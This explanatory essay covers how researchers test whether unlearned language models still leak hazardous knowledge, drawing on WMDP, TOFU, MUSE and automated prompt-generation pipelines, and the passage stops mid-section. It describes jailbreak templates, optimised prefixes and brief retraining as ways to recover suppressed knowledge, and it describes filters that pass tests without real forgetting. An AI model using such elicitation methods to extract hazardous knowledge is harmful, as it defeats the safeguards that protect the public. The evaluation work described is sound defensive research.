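# Generating prompts to test whether unlearned language models still produce hazardous content

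## What unlearning claims to do and how prompts test the claim

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a model after training. For a large language model, the goal is that it no longer has, or no longer shows, that knowledge, while its other abilities stay the same. The early motives were privacy and copyright. More recently, researchers have also tried to remove hazardous knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users keep finding ways around the refusals ("jailbreaks"). *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web introduction to the best-known test in the field, describes unlearning as removing the knowledge that ordinary safeguards only teach a model to suppress, so that even a successful jailbreak cannot retrieve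 it.

The claim that a language model has unlearned something is hard to check because it is a claim about an absence. Evaluators cannot look a fact up in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) because a model spreads each fact over many weights and entangles it with others, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Evaluators instead give the unlearned model a collection of questions or requests, called the prompt set, and look for leaks, which are answers that reveal the target knowledge that unlearning had to remove. Another language model, the generator, now often writes the prompt set. How much a finding of no leaks shows depends on the quality of the prompts.

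### How a model unlearns

Two collections of text define the unlearning task: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) expresses the goal as minimizing forget loss + λ × retain loss. The forget loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set, the retain loss stays low while the model still handles the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Unlearning methods differ mostly in the forget loss they use.

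Gradient ascent is the oldest of the common unlearning methods. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) reported in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* that this alone made larger models forget chosen passages with little or no loss of general ability. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates stay strong even after the model has lost the text, until its output turns to gibberish.

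Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by using only the worse answers and treating every forget text as one. As a text becomes less probable than it was under the original model, NPO pushes its probability down less strongly. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that the model then approaches collapse exponentially more slowly.

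Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text, instead of its output. It trains the model to shift the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction on forget texts, while a retain term keeps the activations on other text near their original values.

A blunter approach, which Fan and colleagues class as a separate family, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This approach clearly shows a difficulty that the other methods share.

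### Gone, withheld or broken

An unlearned model may fail to produce a target fact for one of three reasons. The knowledge may be gone, so the model behaves like one that never read the forget set. The model may still hold the fact but not output it, at least in response to this question. Or the unlearning may have damaged the model so that it produces nonsense. A simple count of leaks is zero in all three cases.

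Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a model still had knowledge it had been trained to lose. In an earlier project, developers had made the model, "Who's Harry Potter", by training Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on altered text to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They scored how much familiarity with the books it showed when continuing a passage, and its score was 77% below the original model's. But when Lynch and colleagues gave both models trivia questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on the short-answer ones. Its training had steered it away from writing Potter-flavoured prose, which is what the familiarity score measured.

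Damage to a model is easier to spot when someone reads its answers. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked an unlearned model about the next step in an invented writer's career and got a sentence that trailed off into "running running running". Such a model leaks nothing but is useless, so serious tests also include questions from the retain set.

Telling whether knowledge is gone or only withheld is much harder. Shankar and colleagues sort results into behavioural suppression, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model trained without the forget set. None of the method families they review achieves true forgetting.

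### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

The field started with fixed lists of questions. The best-known list for hazards is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with the unlearning method RMU. The list has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. (The first release had 4,157 questions and came with a forerunner of RMU called CUT.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a language model, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

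A public list of dangerous facts would be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed the biology and chemistry questions, and lawyers helped check the full set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biosecurity questions as a private set. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the hazardous knowledge they leave out.

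Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. In the first release, CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%, though its scores on the virology and computer security sections dropped substantially.

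Because a model might retain knowledge that its answers don't show, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the right option from the model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated jailbreak search on one question from each subject. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but a larger unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They interpret this as a sign of resilience, and it may be one. But a model that had never been trained on the subject would give a fluent wrong answer, so the gibberish is also consistent with local damage to the model.

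WMDP accuracy is still a standard measure of unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to measure how well models forget hazardous knowledge, although Fan and colleagues find that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning worked.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether a model can forget invented authors rather than hazardous content. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, invent 200 authors and write 20 questions with answers about each. In a trial batch, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles often used the words "echoes", "shadows" and "tides", so the team specified birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other details in advance. A model first learns about all 200 authors through fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*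 (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE* from real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They cut the text into excerpts, had GPT-4 write questions that only the excerpt could answer, and discarded any question whose answer did not appear word for word in the text. Because GPT-4 worked from randomly drawn excerpts, the questions may not cover every fact.

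Studies of invented novelists and old news supply much of the evidence about hazard tests because they allow a comparison that WMDP does not. The standard of true forgetting is the retrained model, one that trained from scratch without the forget set. For hazardous biology, somebody would have to find every relevant passage in the original training data and then repeat the whole training run, at enormous cost. In TOFU and MUSE the target knowledge entered through one short fine-tuning stage, on top of a base model that had never seen it. Researchers go back to that base model and fine-tune it again on the retain set alone, which is cheap. ("From scratch" here means from the base model.)

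The comparison changes how one reads a score. Lee and colleagues measured how far each answer overlapped in wording with the correct one, from 0 to 100. Some of their results on news articles:

| Model | Score on forget-set questions | Score on retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 31.0 | 27.3 |
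| NPO with training on retained text | 54.6 | 40.5 |

A model that never read the articles still scores 33.1, because a guess often shares words with the correct answer. Zero is therefore not the goal, and here it indicates a broken model. The failure in the fourth row is easier to miss. On the forget questions, that model scores almost the same as the retrained one, and only the second column shows that it has also lost half its other knowledge of the news.

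Maini and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. For each question, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. The ratio is low when the model knows the fact. They then test whether the ratios of the unlearned and retrained models could have come from the same distribution. When the task was to forget just two authors, all four methods they tried failed because the test still distinguished the unlearned models from the retrained one.

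Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP because, they object, the preliminary fine-tuning in the other benchmarks weakens a model's general abilities, making it harder to measure how much unlearning weakens them. A fact learned from one small dataset may also be easier to remove than one that appeared in thousands of training documents. Maini and colleagues chose obscure invented people partly because they were unsure what it would mean for a model to forget a former president. TOFU and MUSE are therefore probably a better guide to how tests miss leaks than to how thoroughly a method would remove knowledge of virology.

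### One fact through the whole test

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model on an invented encyclopedia, then used unlearning to try to remove the entry on the port of Korvath. The entry says that the founder, Ilse Tamm, cast the town's great bell in 1712 from melted ship anchors. An evaluator wants to know whether the unlearning removed the detail about the anchors.

She begins by listing the facts in the target knowledge, such as who cast the bell, when, and from what. Coverage is the share of listed facts that at least one prompt tests, so if prompts test eight of ten facts, coverage is 80%. The figure depends entirely on the list. If she leaves out the entry's statement that the fishing fleet stayed in harbour that winter for lack of anchors, the model can still tell that story while she measures full coverage and finds no leak.

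The generator then writes prompts. It can easily produce a hundred versions of "What did Ilse Tamm melt down to make the bell?", but they may all fail to elicit the answer because, as Maini and colleagues warn, unlearning sometimes changes a model's output only on questions close to a particular one. The hundred versions lack diversity, the degree to which prompts differ in wording, form and subject. A request for a walking tour of the harbour might lead the model to mention the anchors when the direct question does not.

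Generators also produce off-topic prompts, so the evaluator keeps only relevant ones, meaning those that ask for the target knowledge and can't be answered without it. "How do founders cast bells?" fails this test because any model can answer it without knowledge of Korvath. If the filter is too lax, irrelevant prompts lower the measured leak rate. Five leaks from 50 relevant prompts make a rate of 10%, but adding 150 irrelevant prompts reduces it to 2.5%. A filter that is too strict can also understate leakage, for instance by keeping only prompts that contain the word "bell" and so discarding the one about the idle fleet. It helps to try the prompts on the original model as well, because if that model can't answer them either, the unlearned model's failure is not evidence that unlearning worked.

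At each step of its answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives each prompt one fixed answer. Suppose that answer is now "church silver", but "ship anchors" would appear in 5% of randomly sampled answers. Greedy decoding would never produce "ship anchors", and a single random sample would miss it 95% of the time. Maini and colleagues use "illusion of forgetting" for a related case, in which the greedy answer is wrong but the probability of the right one has not changed.

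A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each answer is a leak. A program that searches for the words "ship anchors" will miss a leak such as "the iron that once held the fleet at its moorings". The judge should also record refusals and gibberish separately from fluent wrong answers. Otherwise, a model that is withholding the knowledge or has been damaged will be counted as having successfully unlearned it.

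Finally, the evaluator totals the leaks and compares the leak rate with that of a retrained model, because guessing alone answers a question such as "Was it church silver or ship anchors?" correctly half the time. Even a sound average can mislead. If 3 prompts in 1,000 leak every time and the rest never do, the leak rate is 0.3%, but anyone who happens to use one of the three gets the fact. The rare prompts or answers where leaks are concentrated are called the tail. An evaluator who drew only 100 prompts from the same source would find no leaking prompts about three times in four.

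## Writing the prompts with a language model and removing the irrelevant ones

The evaluator in the Korvath example can give her generator the encyclopedia entry and ask for questions about it. No single entry covers biosecurity, so someone testing whether a model has unlearned it has to give the generator something else, which may be a collection of texts, a written policy or only the name of a subject. The choice considerably affects the prompts the generator writes.

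### What the generator starts from

A source text gives the evaluator the most control, because she can look up the answer to each question. The MUSE team had GPT-4 write questions from excerpts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. But the questions can't go beyond the text. If the evaluator's copy of the Korvath entry lacks the paragraph about the idle fishing fleet, nothing will prompt the generator to write a question about it. For a hazardous subject, somebody also has to collect and store the dangerous texts.

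Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, describes a tool from his own company, Aymara AI, that turns written policies on what a model must not do into test prompts. He gave it a description of the kind of system under test and ten policies of two or three sentences each, on topics such as misinformation and self-harm, and it generated 25 prompts per policy. For a policy banning false or unverified claims, for example, it produced a question about whether NASA staged the moon landing. That is a reasonable test of behaviour, but a model needs no special knowledge to fail it and can pass by refusing. An unlearning test has to establish whether the model still holds particular facts, so a policy helps mainly with deciding which subjects to ask about.

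Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, do something similar for chatbots at Singapore's government technology agency. They first write a taxonomy of risks, with a definition and examples for each, then collect prompts for every entry. They aren't testing unlearning either, but a taxonomy has an advantage over a subject name alone because a colleague can read it and notice what is missing.

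The name of a subject asks least of the evaluator and leaves most to the generator.

### From a subject's name to 20,000 sentences

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start with only the subject's name. They wanted to replace the experts who gather papers and code for a forget set, because they say this work may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the generator and instruct it to act as a scholar with more than twenty years' experience in the subject.

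The generator first names ten subdomains. For each one, it drafts 20 bullet points for a textbook at each of four levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), for a total of 800. It then writes five chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in all. The pipeline splits these chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The pipeline uses all these steps because a model asked thousands of times for a chapter on biosecurity tends to repeat itself. Zhu and colleagues measured the repetition with Self-BLEU, a score that rises as texts share more wording. The full pipeline scored 0.758 on biosecurity. The score rose to 0.880 without the bullet points, to 0.899 without the reading levels as well, and to 0.930 when the generator got only the subject's name, so most of the reduction in repetition came from the bullet points.

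It is less clear that the extra variety improved unlearning. Zhu and colleagues' utility score is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the forget questions minus half the percentage drop in general ability. On biosecurity, the full pipeline scored 17.8 and the stripped-down versions scored between 12.7 and 14.2. On the Harry Potter books, the full pipeline scored 28.1, compared with 21.7 without any intermediate steps. On cybersecurity, the steps made almost no difference.

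To check relevance, the researchers drew 5,000 samples from the textbook set and from each rival set, and showed them in pairs to two other language models. The models were given up to 200 words of each sample and picked the one more relevant to the subject. They usually picked the textbook sample, even over material experts gathered for WMDP. The exceptions were in cybersecurity, where one model picked the textbook less often than either the expert set or a plain list of key facts from GPT-4o-mini.

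However, "more relevant to biosecurity" is an easy standard to meet. One published sample from the biosecurity textbook explains how people in different cultures stay healthy and mentions drinking tea. Another recommends working with indigenous peoples. An unlearned model should still be able to answer questions about either, so prompts built on such passages would not test the target knowledge.

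The unlearning results were also mixed. When Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, a small open model, its accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 67.5% to 30.9% with either the expert set or the textbook. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the expert set, but only to 49.2% with the textbook. The textbook may lack much of the material the questions cover, although the unlearning method's settings also affect these numbers.

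They also tried a set of real documents that matched the single word "Biology". With one unlearning method, that set cut Mistral's score on a college biology exam from 72.9% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. Because the documents were chosen so loosely, the model lost ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

### Drawing the material out of the target model

GPT-4o-mini can't fit a forget set exactly to what another model has learned. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces BiForget, a program that has the target model, the one about to undergo unlearning, write its own forget set. A stronger model, GPT-5, writes the request templates once at the start, and the target model generates the forget set from them.

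BiForget prompts the target model to list the main concepts, characters or events of a subject, then explain the significance of each in two or three sentences. It varies the randomness of the sampling and keeps the answers that a classifier labels as on topic. As answers accumulate, it measures the average distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It stops when new answers barely change this average.

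BiForget uses a further round of prompts to find knowledge that plain questions miss. It sends 1,000 requests built on known jailbreak templates. It also has the model write 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and keeps those to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign that it has memorised them. Xu and colleagues report that leaving this round out worsened a measure of privacy leakage. But they ran that comparison with gradient ascent, after which the model scored zero on retained knowledge, so the result is weak evidence that the extra round matters.

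When the request is to forget a single statement, BiForget has the model reword it. Rewording raised the diversity score from 0.435 to 0.547 on TOFU's smallest forget set and from 0.595 to 0.634 on its largest.

The table compares the sets for whole subjects. Distance is how far the closest passages in a sample of the set are from the subject's name, so lower is better. Diversity is the average difference in meaning between passages, so higher is better. Size is the number of 128-token chunks.

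| Subject | Forget set | Distance | Diversity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | The books | 36.4 | 0.528 | 8,401 |
| Harry Potter | Textbook | 48.1 | 0.532 | 20,806 |
| Harry Potter | BiForget | 14.9 | 0.582 | 4,122 |
| Biosecurity | WMDP's expert set | 44.4 | 0.137 | 24,453 |
| Biosecurity | Textbook | 29.7 | 0.153 | 20,505 |
| Biosecurity | BiForget | 19.9 | 0.363 | 9,196 |
| Cybersecurity | WMDP's expert set | 9.0 | 0.169 | 1,000 |
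| Cybersecurity | Textbook | 63.4 | 0.161 | 20,893 |
| Cybersecurity | BiForget | 49.4 | 0.324 | 9,403 |

BiForget's sets are smaller and more varied than the textbooks, but the distance column should be read with some caution. It rates the Harry Potter books as less relevant to Harry Potter than BiForget's summaries of them. The measure seems to give better scores to text that discusses a subject by name, which summaries do much more than novels. It also uses only the closest passages, so a set could contain plenty of irrelevant material and still score well. For example, one of BiForget's published biosecurity samples is a cartoon villain's speech about taking over the world, which has nothing to do with biosecurity.

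Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using the target model. Training on its output comes closer to ideal forgetting than training on another model's output if the target model's output more closely resembles the text it should forget. They assume this closer resemblance and support the assumption with a comparison on Harry Potter. The target model's set had a distance of 14.9, against 18.0 for one from Llama 3 and 19.7 for one from Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. But this target model came from MUSE, whose developers had fine-tuned it on the books, which gave it an obvious advantage.

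Small differences between forget sets probably mean little. For the biosecurity textbook with RMU on Llama 3 8B, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 33.0%, while Zhu and colleagues report 49.2%, even though Xu and colleagues say they followed the earlier settings.

### One generator for both the forget set and the test

Both teams built their pipelines to make forget sets and tested their models on questions from other sources, such as WMDP. Either pipeline would be easy to adapt to write test prompts, for instance by asking for questions where Zhu and colleagues ask for chapters. But this becomes a problem when the same generator has also written the forget set.

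Suppose the developer of the Korvath model had used the textbook pipeline to write the forget set, and the pipeline's bullet points covered the founder, the bell and the harbour, but not the winter when the fishing fleet stayed in port. The evaluator runs the same pipeline to write her questions and gets much the same bullet points. The developer never trained the model to forget the story of the fleet, and the evaluator doesn't ask about it, so she finds no leaks and misses this gap in the unlearning.

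In *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that training on material similar to the test can produce a score that looks like successful unlearning, through familiarity with the style of the questions. They left the model's knowledge alone and trained a simple classifier to recognise hazardous questions, so that a system could withhold the answers. When they trained it on WMDP's forget texts, it did no better than chance at spotting WMDP's questions. They then trained it on half of those questions and half of the harmless exam questions. On the other half, the system's biosecurity accuracy was 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%, but it did worse than RMU on cybersecurity, at 39.8% against 28.2% (lower is better).

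Using a different generator for the test should help, but two models trained on much the same websites may leave out the same things. It is safer to base the test on something the first generator wasn't given, such as an expert's list of facts. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also include some held-back questions in formats developers haven't seen.

### Four checks for relevance

Some of the generator's prompts will be useless whatever it starts from, but four checks catch most of them. In the Korvath test, the target fact is that Ilse Tamm cast the bell from melted ship anchors, and each check would reject a different kind of question.

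**The prompt is well formed.** "According to the passage, what did she melt down?" fails because the prompt doesn't include the passage or identify "she." A generator working from excerpts can easily write such a question, since its own input includes the passage. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues ask for "self-contained" bullet points and chapters. Goh and colleagues add that each prompt should avoid vague wording and target one risk, so that a failure has a clear cause.

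**The original model could answer the prompt.** "Which ship gave up the first anchor?" fails this test if the encyclopedia never named the ship and the generator made up the detail. The evaluator can find such prompts by running the whole set on the original model.

Expert-written tests have this problem too. In the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues report, the original model got 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions right, where guessing gives 25%. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.44, so *k* is about 0.25. On that simple assumption, three quarters of the questions couldn't show any forgetting, because the model never knew the answers. It scored 63.7% on biosecurity, so on the same assumption it knew about half of those answers.

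This check can also remove good prompts. Developers train many models to refuse hazardous questions, so the original model may refuse one it could answer. The evaluator should review refusals separately instead of counting them as missing knowledge. A generator like BiForget's, which prompts the target model for what it has learned, should produce fewer unanswerable questions, although the target model can also make up facts.

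**The prompt doesn't contain its own answer.** "How did Ilse Tamm melt the ship anchors for her bell?" fails because any model can repeat "ship anchors" in its reply, and a careless judge would count that as a leak.

**A useful prompt has an unambiguous target.** "What is special about the bell of Korvath?" is too vague, because a model might truthfully reply that Tamm cast it in 1712, and leaving out the anchors wouldn't show that it had forgotten them. Sometimes the benchmark itself is ambiguous about what the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues cite RWKU, which asks models to forget 200 celebrities but keep knowledge of "neighbouring" subjects, without specifying which texts to forget. Methods that do well on either the forgetting or the retention part tend to do badly on the other, perhaps because some facts belong to both.

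Some prompts that fail the last check are still worth keeping. The request for a walking tour of Korvath, for example, is ambiguous in this way but still useful. The evaluator could put such prompts in a separate group and count any leaks they produce, without treating the absence of a leak as evidence of forgetting. That would keep them from diluting the leak rate.

### Information that the test itself supplies

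A prompt can give away an answer less openly than the question about melting the anchors does. Feng and colleagues propose a general rule, minimal information injection, under which an evaluation should avoid giving the model new information about what it is supposed to have forgotten. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether a correct answer came from the model or from the test.

They began with tests that briefly retrain an unlearned model to see whether its knowledge comes back. In an earlier study they cite, an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. After training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. That looks like strong evidence that unlearning had never removed the knowledge.

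Feng and colleagues tested whether retraining could raise a model's score even if it had never learned the relevant facts. They used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, so its training data couldn't have included TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of their multiple-choice questions and then tested it on questions about other authors. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author don't help answer questions about another. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model find the right option. Perhaps the correct answers tended to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. The experiment shows that generated questions can contain unintended clues, though it doesn't show that the WMDP result was spurious.

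Their other concern was the optimised prefix, a string of tokens that an automated search finds and the evaluator places before every question. In earlier work, a 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biosecurity questions. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information that takes. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so getting 55% of the questions right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, so the prefix could in principle have held all of those correct answers.

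The prefix had room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contained them. The search had used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the others would have got into the prefix. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP questions until it had overfitted to them. They used seven questions to find a prefix that worked on this model, then gave the prefix to the original version, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the prefix carried knowledge from one model to the other. It may have, but it may also have made the original better at choosing the right letter for facts it had already learned. In a related test, a prefix helped much less when the model had to write out its answer.

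They recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test can add. The same worry applies to ordinary prompts, though far less than to optimised prefixes. For Korvath, the evaluator can try her prompts on the retrained model, which was never trained on the entry. If it often answers "ship anchors", the prompts are revealing the answer. Nobody has a retrained model for biosecurity, but there she could show a model the answer options without the question and see whether it still picks the right one more often than chance.

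### Small changes that reverse a result

Even relevant prompts without clues can give misleading results if they are all alike. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% measured success with separate forget and retain questions. They then made small changes to the popular tests, using only sensible English questions on each test's subject and no jailbreaks.

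For TOFU, each prompt joined two existing questions, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. The retrained model correctly answered the question about the second author and gave a wrong answer about the first, as it should. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors declined both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and scramble them, classified the pair as permitted and answered both correctly, a leak that neither question had caused alone.

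Across many such pairs, the refusing model and ECO both did much worse on the authors they should have known. Gradient ascent had looked weaker on the ordinary test, but its score stayed almost the same, so the small change to the questions altered how the methods compared.

The paired questions break Goh and colleagues' rule that each prompt should have a single target. The rule makes results easier to interpret, but an evaluator who applies it strictly will delete the kind of prompt that exposed ECO. It would be better to filter the single questions first and then combine some that pass.

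The change to WMDP was smaller still. Its retain questions come from a general knowledge exam, and Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19. That name appears often in the forget texts. They kept the right answer and left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The original model generally did slightly better than before. RMU had seemed to leave general knowledge almost intact on the standard test, but with the new option the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% overall, to near the level of guessing.

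Thaker and colleagues also showed that a system can easily pass a test without any unlearning. In all but one TOFU example, the question or its answer contains the author's full name. A filter that searches for these names and replaces the answer with an apology therefore blocked 99.7% to 100% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. On WMDP, an early version of ECO relied on an unintended clue from the test software, which introduces each question with its topic. Only harmless topics contained the word "college". When they removed the introduction, ECO's classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

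Language models can introduce the same kind of accident because they often repeat stock phrases. If a generator opens every forget question with "In the history of Korvath" and every retain question some other way, a system can learn to recognise the phrase. The evaluator should have the same generator write both sets from the same templates, then check whether a simple program can tell them apart by their wording alone.

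### Refusals, weak knowledge and expert review

A language model asked to write prompts about hazardous subjects may have been trained to avoid them. It might refuse, which is easy to notice. Writing milder prompts than the evaluator asked for is a bigger problem, because the result still looks like a prompt set.

There are hints of this in Contreras's work. The standard inputs were enough for most of his ten policies, but he had to supply hand-written examples for hate speech, copyright and sexually explicit material. For explicit material, he also added instructions not to write stories or soften unsafe topics. He describes these three policies as more nuanced or less well-specified and doesn't mention refusals, but the instructions suggest that the generator had been producing milder prompts than he wanted. The tea-drinking passage in the biosecurity textbook might have a similar cause,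 but it could equally be due to the request for "age-appropriate" text for elementary schools.

A generator may also lack the knowledge to ask good questions. Xu and colleagues attribute BiForget's weaker results on cybersecurity to this. Its forget set there was much further from the subject's name than the expert set was, and the target model had answered only 47.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, against 71.1% on biosecurity. Their explanation is plausible but can't be complete, since the textbook from GPT-4o-mini was even further away. They suggest giving the model a few good examples, which would require some of the human effort the method was meant to save.

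Gaps in the target model's knowledge are less of a problem when it generates a test than when it generates a forget set, because it can't leak what it never learned. But it may be able to answer questions that it wouldn't generate. An outside generator with more knowledge of the subject can supply those questions, and the check against the original model will remove the ones that are too hard.

The usual safeguard is expert review, as with WMDP. Experts can tell whether a question is correct and whether the question itself reveals too much. A grader that only measures relevance to a subject's name can't check either. But at one minute each, 20,000 sentences would take a reviewer more than 330 hours. Goh and colleagues advise starting with a set small enough for people to read and expanding it gradually. In their pilot, they collected 1,600 basic prompts and used templates to turn them into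 33,600 harder ones. A specialist could review the substance of a set like that by reading the 1,600, and a colleague without specialist knowledge could check that the templates hadn't garbled the rest.

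## Measuring how much of the target knowledge is tested

To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a list of everything she could have asked about, drawn from a source other than the questions themselves. An expert who reads 1,600 questions about Korvath can judge whether each one is sound, but he can't tell from the questions alone that they omit the winter when the fishing fleet stayed in port.

When test questions are generated from a text, an obvious way to measure coverage is to check how much of the text they draw on. Lee and colleagues generated questions by giving GPT-4 random excerpts from MUSE's news forget set, which left most of the set untested. The set has roughly 0.8 million tokens, or about 390 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each, but the test has only 100 questions, so at least 290 excerpts produced no question. The procedure also doesn't record which facts GPT-4 left out from the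 excerpts it was given.

### Turning the texts into a list of facts

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, present LUCID, a program that makes such a list and writes questions for every item on it. The team described an earlier version, HANKER, in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025), which reported the same main results.

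LUCID records each fact as a triple, which consists of two entities and the relation between them. From the Korvath entry it might extract (bell of Korvath, made from, ship anchors) and (Korvath, founded by, Ilse Tamm). Together the triples form a knowledge graph, a network in which the entities are points and each fact is a line joining two of them. The program takes the forget set and the retain set as input and works in three stages:

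1. It splits both sets into passages, works out whom or what each pronoun refers to, and runs REBEL-large, a model trained to extract relations from text. This gives one collection of triples for each set.
2. It looks up every forget triple in the retain collection. If the same two entities and the same relation appear there, it deletes the triple from the test list.
3. For each remaining triple, it finds the source passage and gives both to a generator, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The generator writes up to five questions with reference answers.

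If *F* is the set of forget triples and *R* is the set of retain triples, the test list *T* = *F* \ *R* contains every triple in *F* that is not also in *R*. The prompt set contains all the questions the generator writes for the triples in *T*.

The second stage is needed because even a retrained model would learn any fact that also appears in the retain set. If the developer wants to keep the encyclopedia's entry on the local coast, and that entry also lists Ilse Tamm as the founder of Korvath, a model that outputs her name has not leaked anything.

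Jiang and colleagues ran LUCID on both parts of MUSE:

| Texts | Facts in the forget set | Facts left after deletion | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Books | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

That is about four questions per fact. The program goes through the list one fact at a time, so it should cover the whole list.

### How much MUSE covers

The list also makes it possible to measure other prompt sets. Jiang and colleagues count a fact as covered if its two entities match entities in MUSE's questions:

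coverage = number of facts whose two entities both match ÷ number of facts on the list

On News, 193 of the 24,763 facts match, so coverage is 0.78%. On Books, 2,922 of the 41,123 facts match, or 7.11%.

This formula counts too many facts as tested because it ignores the relation. "In what year did Ilse Tamm cast the bell of Korvath?" would count as covering every fact that links Tamm to the bell, including who paid her for it and where she is buried in relation to it. On Books, 100 questions are counted as covering 2,922 facts, or about 29 each, which is more than they could really test. Probably a few main characters appear together in many triples, and a single question about two of them counts as covering every triple that links them. Jiang and colleagues say that the measure likely overestimates coverage. It may also miss a fact when the question uses a different form of a name.

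If each question tested exactly one fact, 100 questions could cover at most 0.4% of the News list and 0.24% of the Books list. MUSE's coverage is therefore low mostly because it has so few questions, and better questions wouldn't have raised it much.

Whether low coverage matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A random sample can give a fair estimate of an average while covering almost none of the target knowledge. MUSE's sample is small enough to make that estimate rough. Lee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 43.1 to 56.9 for one unlearned model that scored 50.2 on the news questions. An average also gives very little information about any particular fact. With hazardous knowledge, the evaluator may be worried about a single fact, and she can't rule out that the model will leak it if she never tested for it.

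### Counts and rates

Jiang and colleagues tested models unlearned with MUSE's methods on both sets of questions. Two of these methods add KL regularization, which penalises the model when its predictions on retained text differ from the original model's. Another, task vectors, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

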